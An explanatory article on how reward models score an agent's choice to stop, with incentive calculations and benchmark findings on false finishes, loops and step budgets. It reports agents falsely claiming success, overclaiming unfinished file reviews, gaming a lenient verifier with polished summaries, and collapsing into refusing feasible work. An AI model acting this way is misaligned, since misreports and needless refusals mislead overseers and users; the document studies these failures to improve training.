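# How reward models score an AI agent's decision to stop: false finishes, loops and step budgets

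## How an agent's run ends and how it is scored

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, clicking through a website or querying a database. The model reads the result of each action before choosing the next. In most such systems, the model also decides when to stop, and it may report success on a task it has not completed or keep acting when there is nothing left to do.

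Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, and a numerical score, called the reward, determines which of its choices become more likely. A reward model judges each attempt and produces this score. What an agent learns about stopping therefore depends on how each way a run can end affects the score.

### The agent loop

According to the documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models, a run starts when the model receives an instruction and a list of tools. The model responds with text, a request to use one or more tools, or both. The software runs the tools and returns the results to the model, which responds again. This repeats until the model gives a response that requests no tool. That response is the finish action, the action by which the agent itself ends the run. Other systems provide a named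 action for this, such as submit, stop or report. Whatever the agent states about the result at that point is its finish claim.

Anthropic's worked example is a request to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the code in the second turn, then edits it and reruns the tests in the third, and they pass. In the fourth, it writes that it has fixed the bug. A developer can cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would stop this run before the edit. With a cap of three, the bug is fixed and the tests pass, but the agent has no turn left for its closing message, so the run ends with an error label for reaching the maximum number of turns. The success label goes to runs that the model ended itself. Any reply without a tool request ends the loop, so a run that ends with a wrong claim of success can get that label too.

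Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets developers limit clock time, working time, messages, cost and tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), as well as turns. The reason for limits, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, is that a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing. When a run hits a limit, Inspect scores whatever the run left behind instead of treating the run as an error, and "nearly always" scores it as incorrect.

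Some runs end for reasons unrelated to the agent's decision to stop. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how often errors in the containers hosting the tasks caused failures on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical computer tasks. The rate was 5.8% under strict resource limits and 0.5% with no limits. Most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limits would have failed anyway, since tripling the limits cut the error rate to 2.1% with no clear change in the success rate. Removing the limits raised the success rate by 6 percentage points over the strict setting, partly because the agent could then use methods that needed more resources than the limits allowed. A trainer who records a crash as an ordinary failure penalises the agent for whatever it was doing at the time. A malformed action can also end a run. In *Search More, Think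 Less* (2026), which trains a search agent, a tool call in the wrong format ends the run immediately with a reward of 0.

The full record of a run is its trajectory:

$$\tau = (q, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_T, a_T, o_{T+1})$$

Here $q$ is the instruction, $o_t$ is what the agent observes before step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it then takes, and $o_{T+1}$ is the last observation. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that judge computer-using agents, uses nearly the same notation and adds the agent's written reasoning beside each action. The reward is a number $R(\tau)$ for the whole record, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure.

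The agent's observations come from an underlying state, much of which it may never see. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning and relates it to the usual formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process. Each action moves the environment to a new state, and an observation function determines what the agent sees of that state. On a shopping site, a page with a green tick is an observation, while the entry in the shop's database is part of the state. Whether the task is complete depends on the state, so the agent has to infer it from the observations.

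### Five endings of one task

Take an agent with access to a shop account that holds three open orders, for a lamp, a kettle and a rug. The instruction is to cancel the lamp and the kettle and leave the rug alone. The step budget, the largest number of actions the run may take, is 30. The task is complete when the database lists the lamp and the kettle as cancelled and the rug as open. Five runs might end like this:

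| Ending | What the agent does | Task complete? | Reward for the final state alone | Reward if a correct report is also required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct finish | Cancels both orders, stops at step 14 and reports both as cancelled | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| False finish | Cancels the lamp, opens the kettle's cancellation form without confirming it, stops at step 12 and reports both as cancelled | No | 0 | 0 |
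| Honest stop | Cancels the lamp, gets repeated server errors on the kettle, stops at step 16 and reports that the kettle order still stands | No | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-off, task done | Cancels both orders by step 15, then reopens the order page until step 30 and never reports | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Cut-off, task undone | Cancels the lamp, then clicks a dead button on the kettle's page until step 30 | No | 0 | 0 |

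The two reward columns follow reasonable rules but score one run differently. In that run, the agent cancelled both orders and then stalled, which would satisfy a shopkeeper who looks only at the database but not a customer waiting for an answer.

### Termination and truncation

Reinforcement learning already had terms for part of this grid. Gymnasium distinguishes termination, which depends on the state the agent has reached (it has won, say, or the robot has fallen over), from truncation, which depends on a time limit. A truncated episode could have continued if there had been more time. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that must complete a fixed number of laps as fast as possible. If the end of the last lap terminates the episode, the car may cross the line on a course that would crash it moments later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the end is a truncation,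 the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race continued, which loses it some reward within the race but makes its driving safer near the end.

OpenAI Gym, the library from which Gymnasium descends, reported both events through a single signal named "done". *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post from the Farama Foundation, the organisation behind Gymnasium, explains why version 0.26 split the signal in two. Many users had written code that treated a timeout like reaching the goal, which gives wrong results in algorithms that bootstrap, meaning they estimate the reward still to come after the last step. The post also explains that time limits are useful because they stop an agent from wandering in circles forever.

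In the shop, a finish action counts as a termination whether or not the agent's claim is true. The correct finish, the false finish and the honest stop are therefore all terminations, and the clock truncates the other two runs. A container crash is closest to a truncation because its cause lies outside the task.

How to interpret reaching the 30-step limit depends on whether the limit is part of the task. Under the definitions in Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a limit that is part of the task counts as termination, and the agent's observations must then include the time remaining. If the customer asks for the job within 30 steps and the agent can see a counter, running out of steps is another way to fail. If an engineer picked the limit to save computing costs and the agent never sees it, reaching it is weak evidence about the agent's judgement, because the agent might have stopped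 at step 31.

### Who or what assigns the score

An executable checker is a program that tests the final state directly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the shop, the checker is a short query that reads the status of all three orders. The query has to include the rug order, because otherwise an agent that cancels everything would pass.

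Checkers of this kind are fast, cheap to run and reproducible, but they can reject a good solution their programmer didn't foresee. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a flight-booking test and got the user a better result, which the test as written counted as a failure. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes checkers as precise but costly to design and hard to extend to open-ended tasks on a screen. That cost is a large part of why developers use models instead.

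An outcome reward model takes the instruction and the trajectory and returns one score for the whole run, usually 0 or 1. A process reward model scores individual steps or sub-goals. *CUARewardBench* puts both into one formula, in which a reward model $\mathcal{R}$ predicts

$$\mathcal{R}(\tau) = (\hat{s}, \{\hat{c}_1, \ldots, \hat{c}_{n-1}\})$$

with $\hat{s}$ equal to 1 if the run succeeded and each $\hat{c}_i$ equal to 1 if step $i$ was correct. "Correct" has a definite meaning here: the step raised the probability that the run would succeed. An incorrect step lowered it, and a redundant step left it unchanged. The annotators of *CUARewardBench* largely left redundant steps out, because these do less harm than incorrect ones and are harder to identify reliably. That is a sensible choice for their purpose but an awkward one for questions about stopping, since reopening the order page for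 the tenth time is a redundant step, and under a budget of 30 it is not free. The benchmark also excludes tasks that its source marks as infeasible, where the best an agent can do is to stop and report the obstacle.

A developer can build either kind of reward model by using a general-purpose language model as a judge, without training a specialised scorer. The developer gives the model the task instruction and the record of the run, and prompts it for a verdict. This works on tasks where nobody can write a checker, but the verdicts vary between calls, and Anthropic recommends calibrating them against human graders.

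A judge also scores a run using only the material its developer gives it. Xiong and colleagues compared judging methods on runs from computers, phones and websites, and gave each method at most ten screenshots per run. That limit would leave out about two thirds of the screens in a 30-step run in the shop. Their opening example shows how a result that looks right can mislead a judge. An agent had to change a line-length setting in a code editor, but it set a related option to the requested value of 50 instead. The baseline judges checked the number and missed that it belonged to the wrong setting.

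### From a score to an update

A score of 1 is hard to interpret alone, because the task may be one that the agent nearly always completes. Group-based reinforcement learning handles this by running the same task several times and comparing the runs with one another. Under the leave-one-out rule, each run's advantage is its own reward minus the mean reward of the others. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, write it for a group of $G$ runs with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$:

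$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

A positive advantage makes the actions in that run more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates the rule to work by Kool, van Hoof and Welling in 2019. Part of the rule's appeal is that the trainer needs no second network to estimate how well a run should have gone.

Suppose the five runs in the shop form one group and the reward depends on the final state alone. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Each successful run has an advantage of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and each unsuccessful run has an advantage of 0 − 2/4 = −0.5. If the reward also requires a correct report, only the correct finish scores 1. Its advantage rises to 1, and the other four runs each have an advantage of −0.25.

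The trainer then applies that one number to the entire run, so the finish action gets no separate score. Tai and colleagues, whose research agent may use tools for 75 turns, assign the same advantage to every action in a trajectory. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) does the same in its training objective, which multiplies the log-probability of every action in a run by one advantage. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also trains agents over many turns, applies the same advantage to every token.

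If all the runs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the comparison. This happens when all five runs in a group fail, even if two ended in honest reports and three in false ones.

GRPO, a widely used method related to the leave-one-out rule, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In an example from Tai and colleagues, rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 produce leave-one-out advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, while two rewards only 0.02 apart produce +0.02 and −0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation would make the two pairs of advantages equal. If the runs in a group differ only in a tiny bonus for stopping promptly, that bonus could then count as much as the difference between success and failure does in another group.

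Trainers can leave some runs out of the comparison. *Search More, Think Less* filters out certain failed runs before computing advantages, so that the agent does not learn spurious habits from an unstable environment. When a run is cut off, trainers can score it as a failure, leave it out of the update (masking) or grade it as if the agent had submitted the state it left behind (forced submission).

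### Why one number is no verdict on stopping

With the final-state reward, the agent that stopped at step 14 and the agent that never stopped both get +0.75, and so does each of the fifteen steps the second agent spent reopening the order page. Requiring a correct report removes this credit, but the agent that cancelled both orders then gets −0.25 for the cancellations themselves, the same as the agent that clicked a dead button. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes tests of agents in simulated households more generally for treating three problems as the same failure: never completing the task, completing it without stopping, and reporting success without enough evidence. These problems have different causes and need different remedies.

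An agent can still learn something about stopping from a final score. Over many groups, runs that stop at step 12 with the cancellation form unconfirmed will score lower than runs that go on and confirm it, so the agent should learn to stop early less often. Subtracting the mean of the other runs doesn't change the expected direction of the update, so on average training still favours whatever raises the reward. But it cannot favour one ending over another when both earn the same reward. The false finish and the honest stop each score 0 in both columns of the table, so more runs of the same task would not teach the agent to prefer the true report.

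## When stopping pays: the incentives in a reward rule

The false finish and the honest stop both earn 0 only if the agent has conclusive evidence that the task is undone and the verifier, the model or program that decides whether a run succeeded, detects every false claim. Often neither condition holds. In the shop, the agent may click the button to cancel the kettle order and see the page reload without a message. It can then report success, report that the order may still stand, or spend another step on the task. A short calculation gives the best choice for an agent that only maximizes reward.

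### Claiming success or admitting failure

Let $p$ be the chance that the task is complete, given everything the agent has seen. The verifier fails a share $m$ of successful runs (the false rejection rate) and passes a share $f$ of unfinished runs (the false acceptance rate). The chance that it accepts a claim of success is

$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

An accepted claim earns 1, a rejected claim loses $c$, and an honest stop earns $b$. On average a claim earns $q - (1-q)c$, which is more than $b$ when

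$$q > \frac{b+c}{1+c}$$

The right-hand side is the bar that the chance of acceptance has to clear. Here is how it moves with the two rewards:

| Honest stop earns ($b$) | Rejected claim loses ($c$) | Bar on $q$ | Claim pays under a perfect verifier if | Claim pays with $m = 0.1$, $f = 0.2$ if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $p > 0$ | always |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | $p > 0.10$ | always |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | $p > 0.40$ | $p > 0.29$ |
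| 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | $p > 0.55$ | $p > 0.50$ |
| 0 | 3 | 0.75 | $p > 0.75$ | $p > 0.79$ |

The first row is the ordinary 0/1 reward. Under this rule, claiming success never scores lower than admitting failure, and it has a higher expected reward whenever there is some chance that the task is complete or that the verifier will be fooled. Even an agent that is 95% sure the kettle order still stands does best by reporting it cancelled. The success score in Chen and colleagues' household benchmark also gives 0 to both a truthful report of failure and a false report of success. The benchmark is a test and labels false reports separately, but a developer who trained on the success score alone would create the same incentive.

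With $b = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, a perfect verifier makes a claim worthwhile above $p = 0.4$. The weaker verifier lowers that threshold to 0.29, so the agent gets more expected reward by reporting success even when it thinks the odds are two to one that the work is unfinished. If the threshold with a perfect verifier is 0.75, the weaker verifier raises it instead, because wrongful rejections of finished work then reduce the agent's expected reward more than wrongful acceptances increase it.

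If $f$ alone exceeds the bar, an agent gains by claiming success even when it is certain that the task is undone. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a false acceptance rate of at least 45% for the judging method of WebVoyager, a web-agent benchmark. With a judge that lenient, a bar of 0.4 does not deter false claims. With $b$ still at 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed 0.64 before an agent lost by claiming success on work it knew to be unfinished.

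Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the corresponding argument about questions and answers. If a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, then "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a code patch either passes the unit tests or fails. They propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold $t$ in the prompt. That is the case $b = 0$ and $c = t/(1-t)$, which puts the bar at exactly $t$. (A threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3. The paper's text gives 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

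### Another step of work

The exam comparison leaves out the agent's third option, which is to keep working. Suppose one more step completes an unfinished task with chance $h$ and costs $k$ in reward. The step raises $p$ by $(1-p)h$, and so raises the chance of acceptance by $(1-p)h(1-m-f)$. Working and then claiming beats claiming at once when

$$(1-p)\,h\,(1-m-f)(1+c) > k$$

With $p = 0.6$, $h = 0.2$ and $c = 0.5$, the left side is 0.12 under a perfect verifier and 0.084 under the one with $m = 0.1$ and $f = 0.2$. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the agent continues under the perfect verifier but stops and claims success under the weak one. A weak verifier therefore lets false claims through and also reduces the expected gain from further work. If $f$ is larger than $1-m$, the verifier passes unfinished runs more often than finished ones, and real progress lowers the expected reward.

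This inequality includes the penalty $c$ but not the honest-stop reward $b$, because it compares taking another step with making an immediate claim. When admitting failure is worth more than an immediate claim, the step has to beat $b$ instead. Suppose $p = 0.3$ under a perfect verifier, with $b = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$. An immediate claim is worth −0.05 and an honest stop 0.1. One more step raises $p$ to 0.44, which makes a claim worth 0.16, so the agent should take the step only if the rule deducts less than 0.06 for it. If the honest stop earned no reward, the agent would accept a deduction of up to 0.16, so rewarding honesty makes it less persistent in this example.

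A step can also check the state of the task without changing it, as when the agent reopens the order page to read the kettle's status. Suppose the page shows for certain whether the task is done. At $p = 0.6$, again with $b = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, an agent under a perfect verifier expects a reward of 0.64 if it looks first and 0.40 if it claims success without looking, so looking adds 0.24. Under the weak verifier, looking adds half that. Under a 0/1 reward, it adds nothing unless the agent goes on to repair what it finds, because the agent loses nothing by claiming success whatever the page shows.

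### Where the calculation breaks down

These formulas cover only the next step. That is enough when every step has the same chance of finishing the job, because the gain shrinks as $p$ rises, so a step that isn't worth taking now won't be worth taking later. The formulas give the wrong answer when finishing takes several steps in sequence. For example, opening the kettle's cancellation form doesn't complete the task, so $h$ is 0 for that step, but opening the form and then confirming might complete it nine times in ten. An agent that judged each step on its own would quit before opening the form.

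The formulas also assume that further work never damages a finished task. If an extra step breaks a complete task with probability $d$, it changes $p$ by $(1-p)h - pd$. At $p = 0.6$ and $h = 0.2$, the extra step lowers $p$ when $d$ is above about 0.13. For a coding agent that keeps editing after its tests pass, $d$ may well be that high.

The third assumption, that the verifier's errors do not depend on what the agent does, is the one most likely to fail during training. Suppose that the agent can spend a step on appearances: a confident summary, say, or a final screenshot that omits the rug. If this raises the false acceptance rate by $g$, it raises the chance of acceptance by $(1-p)g$. For the same step cost, it beats real work when

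$$g > h(1-m-f)$$

In the running example, the right side is 0.14, so if polish can raise the false acceptance rate $f$ from 0.20 to above 0.34, the agent does better by polishing than by working. Each success makes $f$ larger, which further reduces the benefit of real work. A value of $f$ measured before training can therefore be much too low by the end. Even without this learning, an agent and a judge that read the same misleading page may make the same mistake, and then $f$ is highest in the runs where the agent mistakes an unfinished task for a finished one.

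Current agents often leave work unfinished without saying so. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review and checked the tool records for which files the agents had opened. The tasks were feasible and the files fitted in the models' context windows. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the final response either falsely claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. These results are what one would expect from agents trained under a low bar and a verifier that reads the report, but they don't identify the cause, because the experiment tested finished products whose training rewards are not public.

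### Training agents to stop honestly

Without a prompt to consider stopping, agents rarely stop when they should. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) altered instructions for on-screen tasks to make them impossible, for example by asking for a click on the red button when every visible button was blue. Agents averaged above 70% on the feasible versions and below 10% on the impossible ones, where the right action was to terminate. Some of these failures happen because agents don't check feasibility by default, even though they can. When the prompt told GPT-5 to check feasibility first, its success on self-contradictory instructions rose from 4.4% to 50.6%, and its score on feasible tasks stayed at 76.2%.

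A training reward can fail to correct that habit even when it includes partial credit. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains tool-using agents to recover from faults, gives an incomplete run up to 0.3, in proportion to the share of required actions it completed. In the shop example, an agent that cancelled only the lamp would earn 0.15, whether it then told the truth about the kettle or lied. The paper acknowledges that its reward has no positive term for correct abstention, and does not claim that the reward teaches agents to abstain.

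Other training methods reward the model directly for abstaining. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) defines abstaining as an extra action that ends generation at once and earns a fixed reward. The developer raises or lowers this reward to set how often the model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

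In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in more detail for agents that search before answering. They began with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on 5,000 example searches. Without a reward for refusing, it answered 55.2% of questions correctly and refused 1.2%, leaving about 44% wrong. A fixed refusal reward of 0.2 reduced wrong answers to about 27%, but correct answers also fell to 48.8%. With a reward of 0.6, correct answers fell to 43.8%.

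Zhang and colleagues' own method sets the refusal reward separately for each question. It estimates $p$, the chance that an earlier version of the model answers correctly, and gives a refusal a reward of $1 - p^{\gamma}$. A smaller $\gamma$ encourages the model to try. At the best setting, $\gamma = 0.2$, attempting an answer has a higher expected reward than refusing once $p$ is above roughly 0.25. A further term lowers the refusal reward when the model refuses more often than expected in a batch, and raises it when the model refuses less. With this method, 52.9% of answers were correct and about 28% were wrong. It removed roughly as many errors as the fixed refusal reward of 0.2 did, but lost about a third as many correct answers.

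*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. Its reward is 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value for a safe fallback, which in mathematics means "I don't know". On problems from the AIME, a hard school competition, the most cautious setting of a 4-billion-parameter model reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. The error rate started high because the model could solve at most about a fifth of the problems. The cautious version abstained on nearly three quarters of them, and most of those abstentions replaced answers that would have been wrong.

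Arora and colleagues' test closest to an agent's run is Minesweeper, where each move is irreversible and the fallback is to end the game with the board uncleared but no mine hit. A model trained on success alone won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. A model trained with a fallback value of 0.5 won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The success-only model made most of its errors late in the game, when winning had become unlikely and playing safe earned nothing. That fits the threshold, although the Minesweeper agent never has to report anything. They did not test coding agents or long runs.

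### Agents that give up too readily

The same kind of reward can keep an agent from learning the task. When Zhang and colleagues trained their search agent without the 5,000 example searches, a refusal reward of just 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of questions. The threshold formula alone would not predict this, since the same model answered 49.3% of questions correctly when refusals earned no reward, far above the 0.05 threshold. But the formula takes $p$ as given, and early in training the agent has not yet learned to search, while a refusal takes one short message and always earns the reward.

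Arora and colleagues saw the same collapse in a maze with an easily reached safe square. Under the leave-one-out rule, every fallback reward they tried from 0.3 upwards produced an agent that only ever went to the safe square. At 0.1, the agent hardly used it. The worked example above, with $b = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, falls within the range that caused the collapse. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the best choice unchanged, so those values are equivalent to a fallback reward of 0.4 with no penalty. A penalty for false claims can therefore make an agent give up, just as a bonus for admissions can.

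Once an agent gives up nearly every time, standard training has trouble bringing it back. Almost every run in a group earns the same fallback reward, so the advantages are close to zero and successes are too rare to reinforce. Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, changes the quantity that training maximises. With fallback value $b$, it becomes

$$(1-b)\log P(\text{success}) + b\log\bigl(1-P(\text{error})\bigr)$$

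The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the agent stays under pressure to solve the task. In practice, the trainer divides the credit for success by the number of successful runs in the group, so a lone success counts heavily. A group with no successes still gives the agent no push towards one. In Minesweeper, GracefulRL did best with a fallback value of 0.5. Leave-one-out training with the same value ended with no wins and no mines hit.

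In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested how high the bar can go before an agent stops trying. They trained a small model on school mathematics with a penalty for wrong answers and 0 for "I don't know". Before training, its answers were right 70% of the time, so by the formula it should keep answering as long as the bar is below 0.70. In one run with the bar at about 0.75 it also kept answering, but in both runs at about 0.90 it fell back on "I don't know". Their explanation for the run at 0.75 is that practice raises the success rate, and the agent recovers if that rate passes the bar before it stops attempting answers.

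The better evidence for the race comes from logic puzzles where the easy option was an unsupported claim. Bottman and Oblomkov compared a reward that checked the model's written justification with one given at random, with the same initial average. In nine matched pairs of runs that began on the wrong side of the threshold, five of the checked runs stayed honest and all nine random-reward runs collapsed. Starting with a high reward for checked attempts and lowering it later also helped. On the harder puzzles, models trained this way ended 78–82% honest, against 20–47% for models trained with the lower reward throughout. The equivalent for honest stops would be to start with a low bar and raise it as the agent improves. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the thresholds rest on one or two runs.

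Rewarding bad news too highly causes a different problem. In the same paper, two code models earned a reward for finding bugs and a smaller one, given without a check, for calling a program correct. When the bug reward was about three times the level at which the two options break even, the models came to call about half of the correct programs buggy. A shop agent trained like this might cancel the kettle order and then report that it still stands.

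Checking that an admission is true would catch that report, but not an agent that stops at step 1 and accurately says that nothing has been cancelled. Rosset and colleagues use a verifier that gives one score for whether the user got the result and another for how well the agent worked. An agent blocked by a login wall or a sold-out product keeps its credit for the work. An agent that gives up after a single failed attempt loses credit, as does one that claims success without evidence. By that standard, the shop agent that met repeated server errors would keep its credit for its work on the kettle, but one that quit at the first error would not. *AgentAbstain* (2026) addresses the same problem by testing agents on pairs of tasks, one that calls for action and one that calls for stopping, so an agent that always gives up fails one task in every pair.

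## Measuring completion and the claim of completion separately

To tell a false finish from an honest stop, an evaluator has to record separately whether the task was complete and what the agent claimed. Chen and colleagues built their household benchmark, VIGIL, around this separation. They ran 20 models on 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, with tasks such as finding an object, opening a fridge or moving an obstacle.

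### Two scores for each episode

At each step, the model gets the instruction and one image from the agent's point of view. It can move, look up or down, act on an object by choosing a point in the image, or report. The simulator never confirms that an action worked, so after switching on a lamp, the agent has to judge from the next image whether the lamp is lit. The model can reread the text of its last 20 turns but can't see the earlier images. The agent can deliberately end an episode only by reporting. Otherwise, the episode ends when the step budget runs out (5 to 40 steps, depending on the task) or the agent has made too many invalid actions.

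The report consists of a status and a short justification. In seven of the eight task families, the agent has a goal to reach and should report success or failure. In the eighth, it looks at an object and reports whether it is on or off, or open or closed. A fixed rule compares the status with the hidden state of the simulator, and each episode gets two scores:

$$W(\tau) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final state } s_T \text{ satisfies the goal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

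$$B(\tau) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } W(\tau)=1 \text{ and the agent ended with a correct report}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the eighth family there is nothing to change, so $W$ records only whether the object's state was observable at the end.

VIGIL also labels failures. A false report is one whose status contradicts the hidden state, and the no-report label means the steps ran out before the agent reported. In the shop example, the agent that left the kettle's cancellation form unconfirmed would get $W=0$, $B=0$ and the false-report label. The agent that cancelled both orders and then kept reopening the order page would get $W=1$, $B=0$ and the no-report label. An honest stop also gets $W=0$ and $B=0$, but its report counts as correct under the matching rule.

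### Similar work, different endings

The table gives the averages of $W$ and $B$ over all episodes, as percentages, for six of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in most detail. The last two columns come from the paper's episode counts.

| Model | $W$ | $B$ | $W-B$ | Falsely claimed success, as a share of episodes with the goal unmet | Never reported, as a share of episodes with the goal met |
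|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 1.3 | 53% | 1% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 3.3 | 59% | 4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 22.5 | 8% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 25% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 4.5 | 43% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 4.1 | 87% | 6% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, but their $B$ scores differ by 19.7 points. Most of that difference comes from missing reports. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes and sent no report in 201 of them. Most of the actions it took after first reaching the goal were movement commands.

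The gap may understate this wandering because $W$ depends on the final state. In one task family, the goal is to be within 1.5 metres of an object, so an agent that reaches the object and then wanders off has $W=0$, the same as an agent that never reached it.

When agents reported completion correctly, they did so soon after meeting the goal, with average delays of 0.9 to 1.9 steps across the ten models. This suggests that an agent that hasn't reported within a few steps is unlikely to report correctly later, though the shortest tasks have a budget of only 5 steps, which leaves little room for a long delay. The averages exclude episodes in which the agent never reported, so they don't show that agents generally notice completion quickly.

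The version of Qwen3-VL-32B that reasons at length before acting met the goal less often than the other version (30.7% against 39.2%) but had a higher $B$ (26.4% against 18.9%). It failed to report success in only 7% of completed episodes, against 42% for the other version, but it falsely claimed success in 38% of episodes where the goal was unmet, against 25%. The reasoning version was therefore more likely to report success whether or not it had finished. Chen and colleagues did not identify the cause.

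The object-state questions reveal a kind of error that a plain stop action would hide. The object is in view at the start, and $W$ was above 80% for nine of the ten models, but $B$ was 5 to 31 points lower than $W$. An agent that looks at a closed microwave, stops promptly and reports that it is open has stopped at the right time but given a wrong report.

### Why a small gap can hide false reports

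A false claim of success on an unfinished task adds 0 to $W$ and 0 to $B$, so it leaves the gap unchanged. An agent that claimed success at the end of every episode would have no gap on the seven goal-reaching families, however rarely it reached the goal. Claude Sonnet 4 comes close to this. Its gap of 4.1 points is similar to Doubao-Seed-1.8's, but it claimed success in 650 of the 748 episodes where it missed the goal. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best scores and the smallest gap of the six, claimed success in more than half of the episodes where it missed the goal.

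Hard tasks also shrink the gap, because it can never be larger than $W$. When the task was to click on a visible object, InternVL3.5-38B had a $W$ of 79.2% and a $B$ of 16.0%. When it had to clear an obstacle first, the scores were 1.6% and 0.8%. The model completed so few episodes of the harder task that the small gap is almost no evidence about its stopping.

Chen and colleagues also recalculated $B$ as if every episode had ended with a report of success, keeping the actions and final states the same. $B$ rose from 17.4% to 29.1% for InternVL3.5-38B and from 18.9% to 28.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B. It fell for the other eight models, but only because "success" is always the wrong answer to a question about whether a microwave is open. On the goal-reaching tasks, always claiming success makes $B$ equal to $W$, and no other way of reporting can give a higher $B$. A developer who trains on $B$ therefore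 has to score false claims separately.

For each false claim of success, VIGIL recorded the agent's progress towards the goal on a scale from 0 to 1. Depending on the model, between 65% and 88% of these claims came at exactly zero progress, meaning the agent had moved no closer to the target and had satisfied no part of the goal. False claims at more than 0.75 were rare or absent. The experiment cannot show whether the agents misjudged what they saw or used the report as a default way to leave the episode. Some near misses may also count as zero, because some tasks have only one yes-or-no condition, such as clicking the right object.

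The paper's broader false-report label is harder to interpret. The paper gives GPT-5.4 a false-report rate of 54.0%, or 540 episodes, but lists only 302 false claims of success. Based on its other counts, at most about 50 more reports could contradict the hidden state. The label may therefore include some truthful admissions of failure, so the table uses the count of false success claims instead.

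### What feedback about movement repaired

Agents that fail to report might have used up their steps bumping into obstacles. To test this, Chen and colleagues reran the ten models with two extra signals after each action, one indicating that an object was too far away to use and the other that something had blocked the agent's path. Neither signal indicated whether the agent had met the goal or should report.

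Four models gained 12 to 13 points in $B$. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Qwen3.5-27B gained a similar amount in $W$, which would be expected if they already reported most of the goals they reached and now reached more. Qwen3.6-27B gained 12.1 points in $B$ but only 8.0 in $W$, and its no-report rate fell by 17.6 points. Losing fewer steps to obstacles may have left it enough steps to report.

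The other six models gained 3 points or less in $B$. InternVL3.5-38B ran into obstacles less often (7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9), but its no-report rate barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 became more cautious, taking 10.8 steps per episode instead of 6.8, and its false-report rate fell by 23.0 points. However, its no-report rate rose by 8.5 points and $B$ rose by only 0.9, so it made hardly any more correct reports.

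The experiment shows that obstacles don't fully explain the failures to report. The signals never gave these models clear evidence that the task was complete, so the experiment didn't test how they would respond to it.

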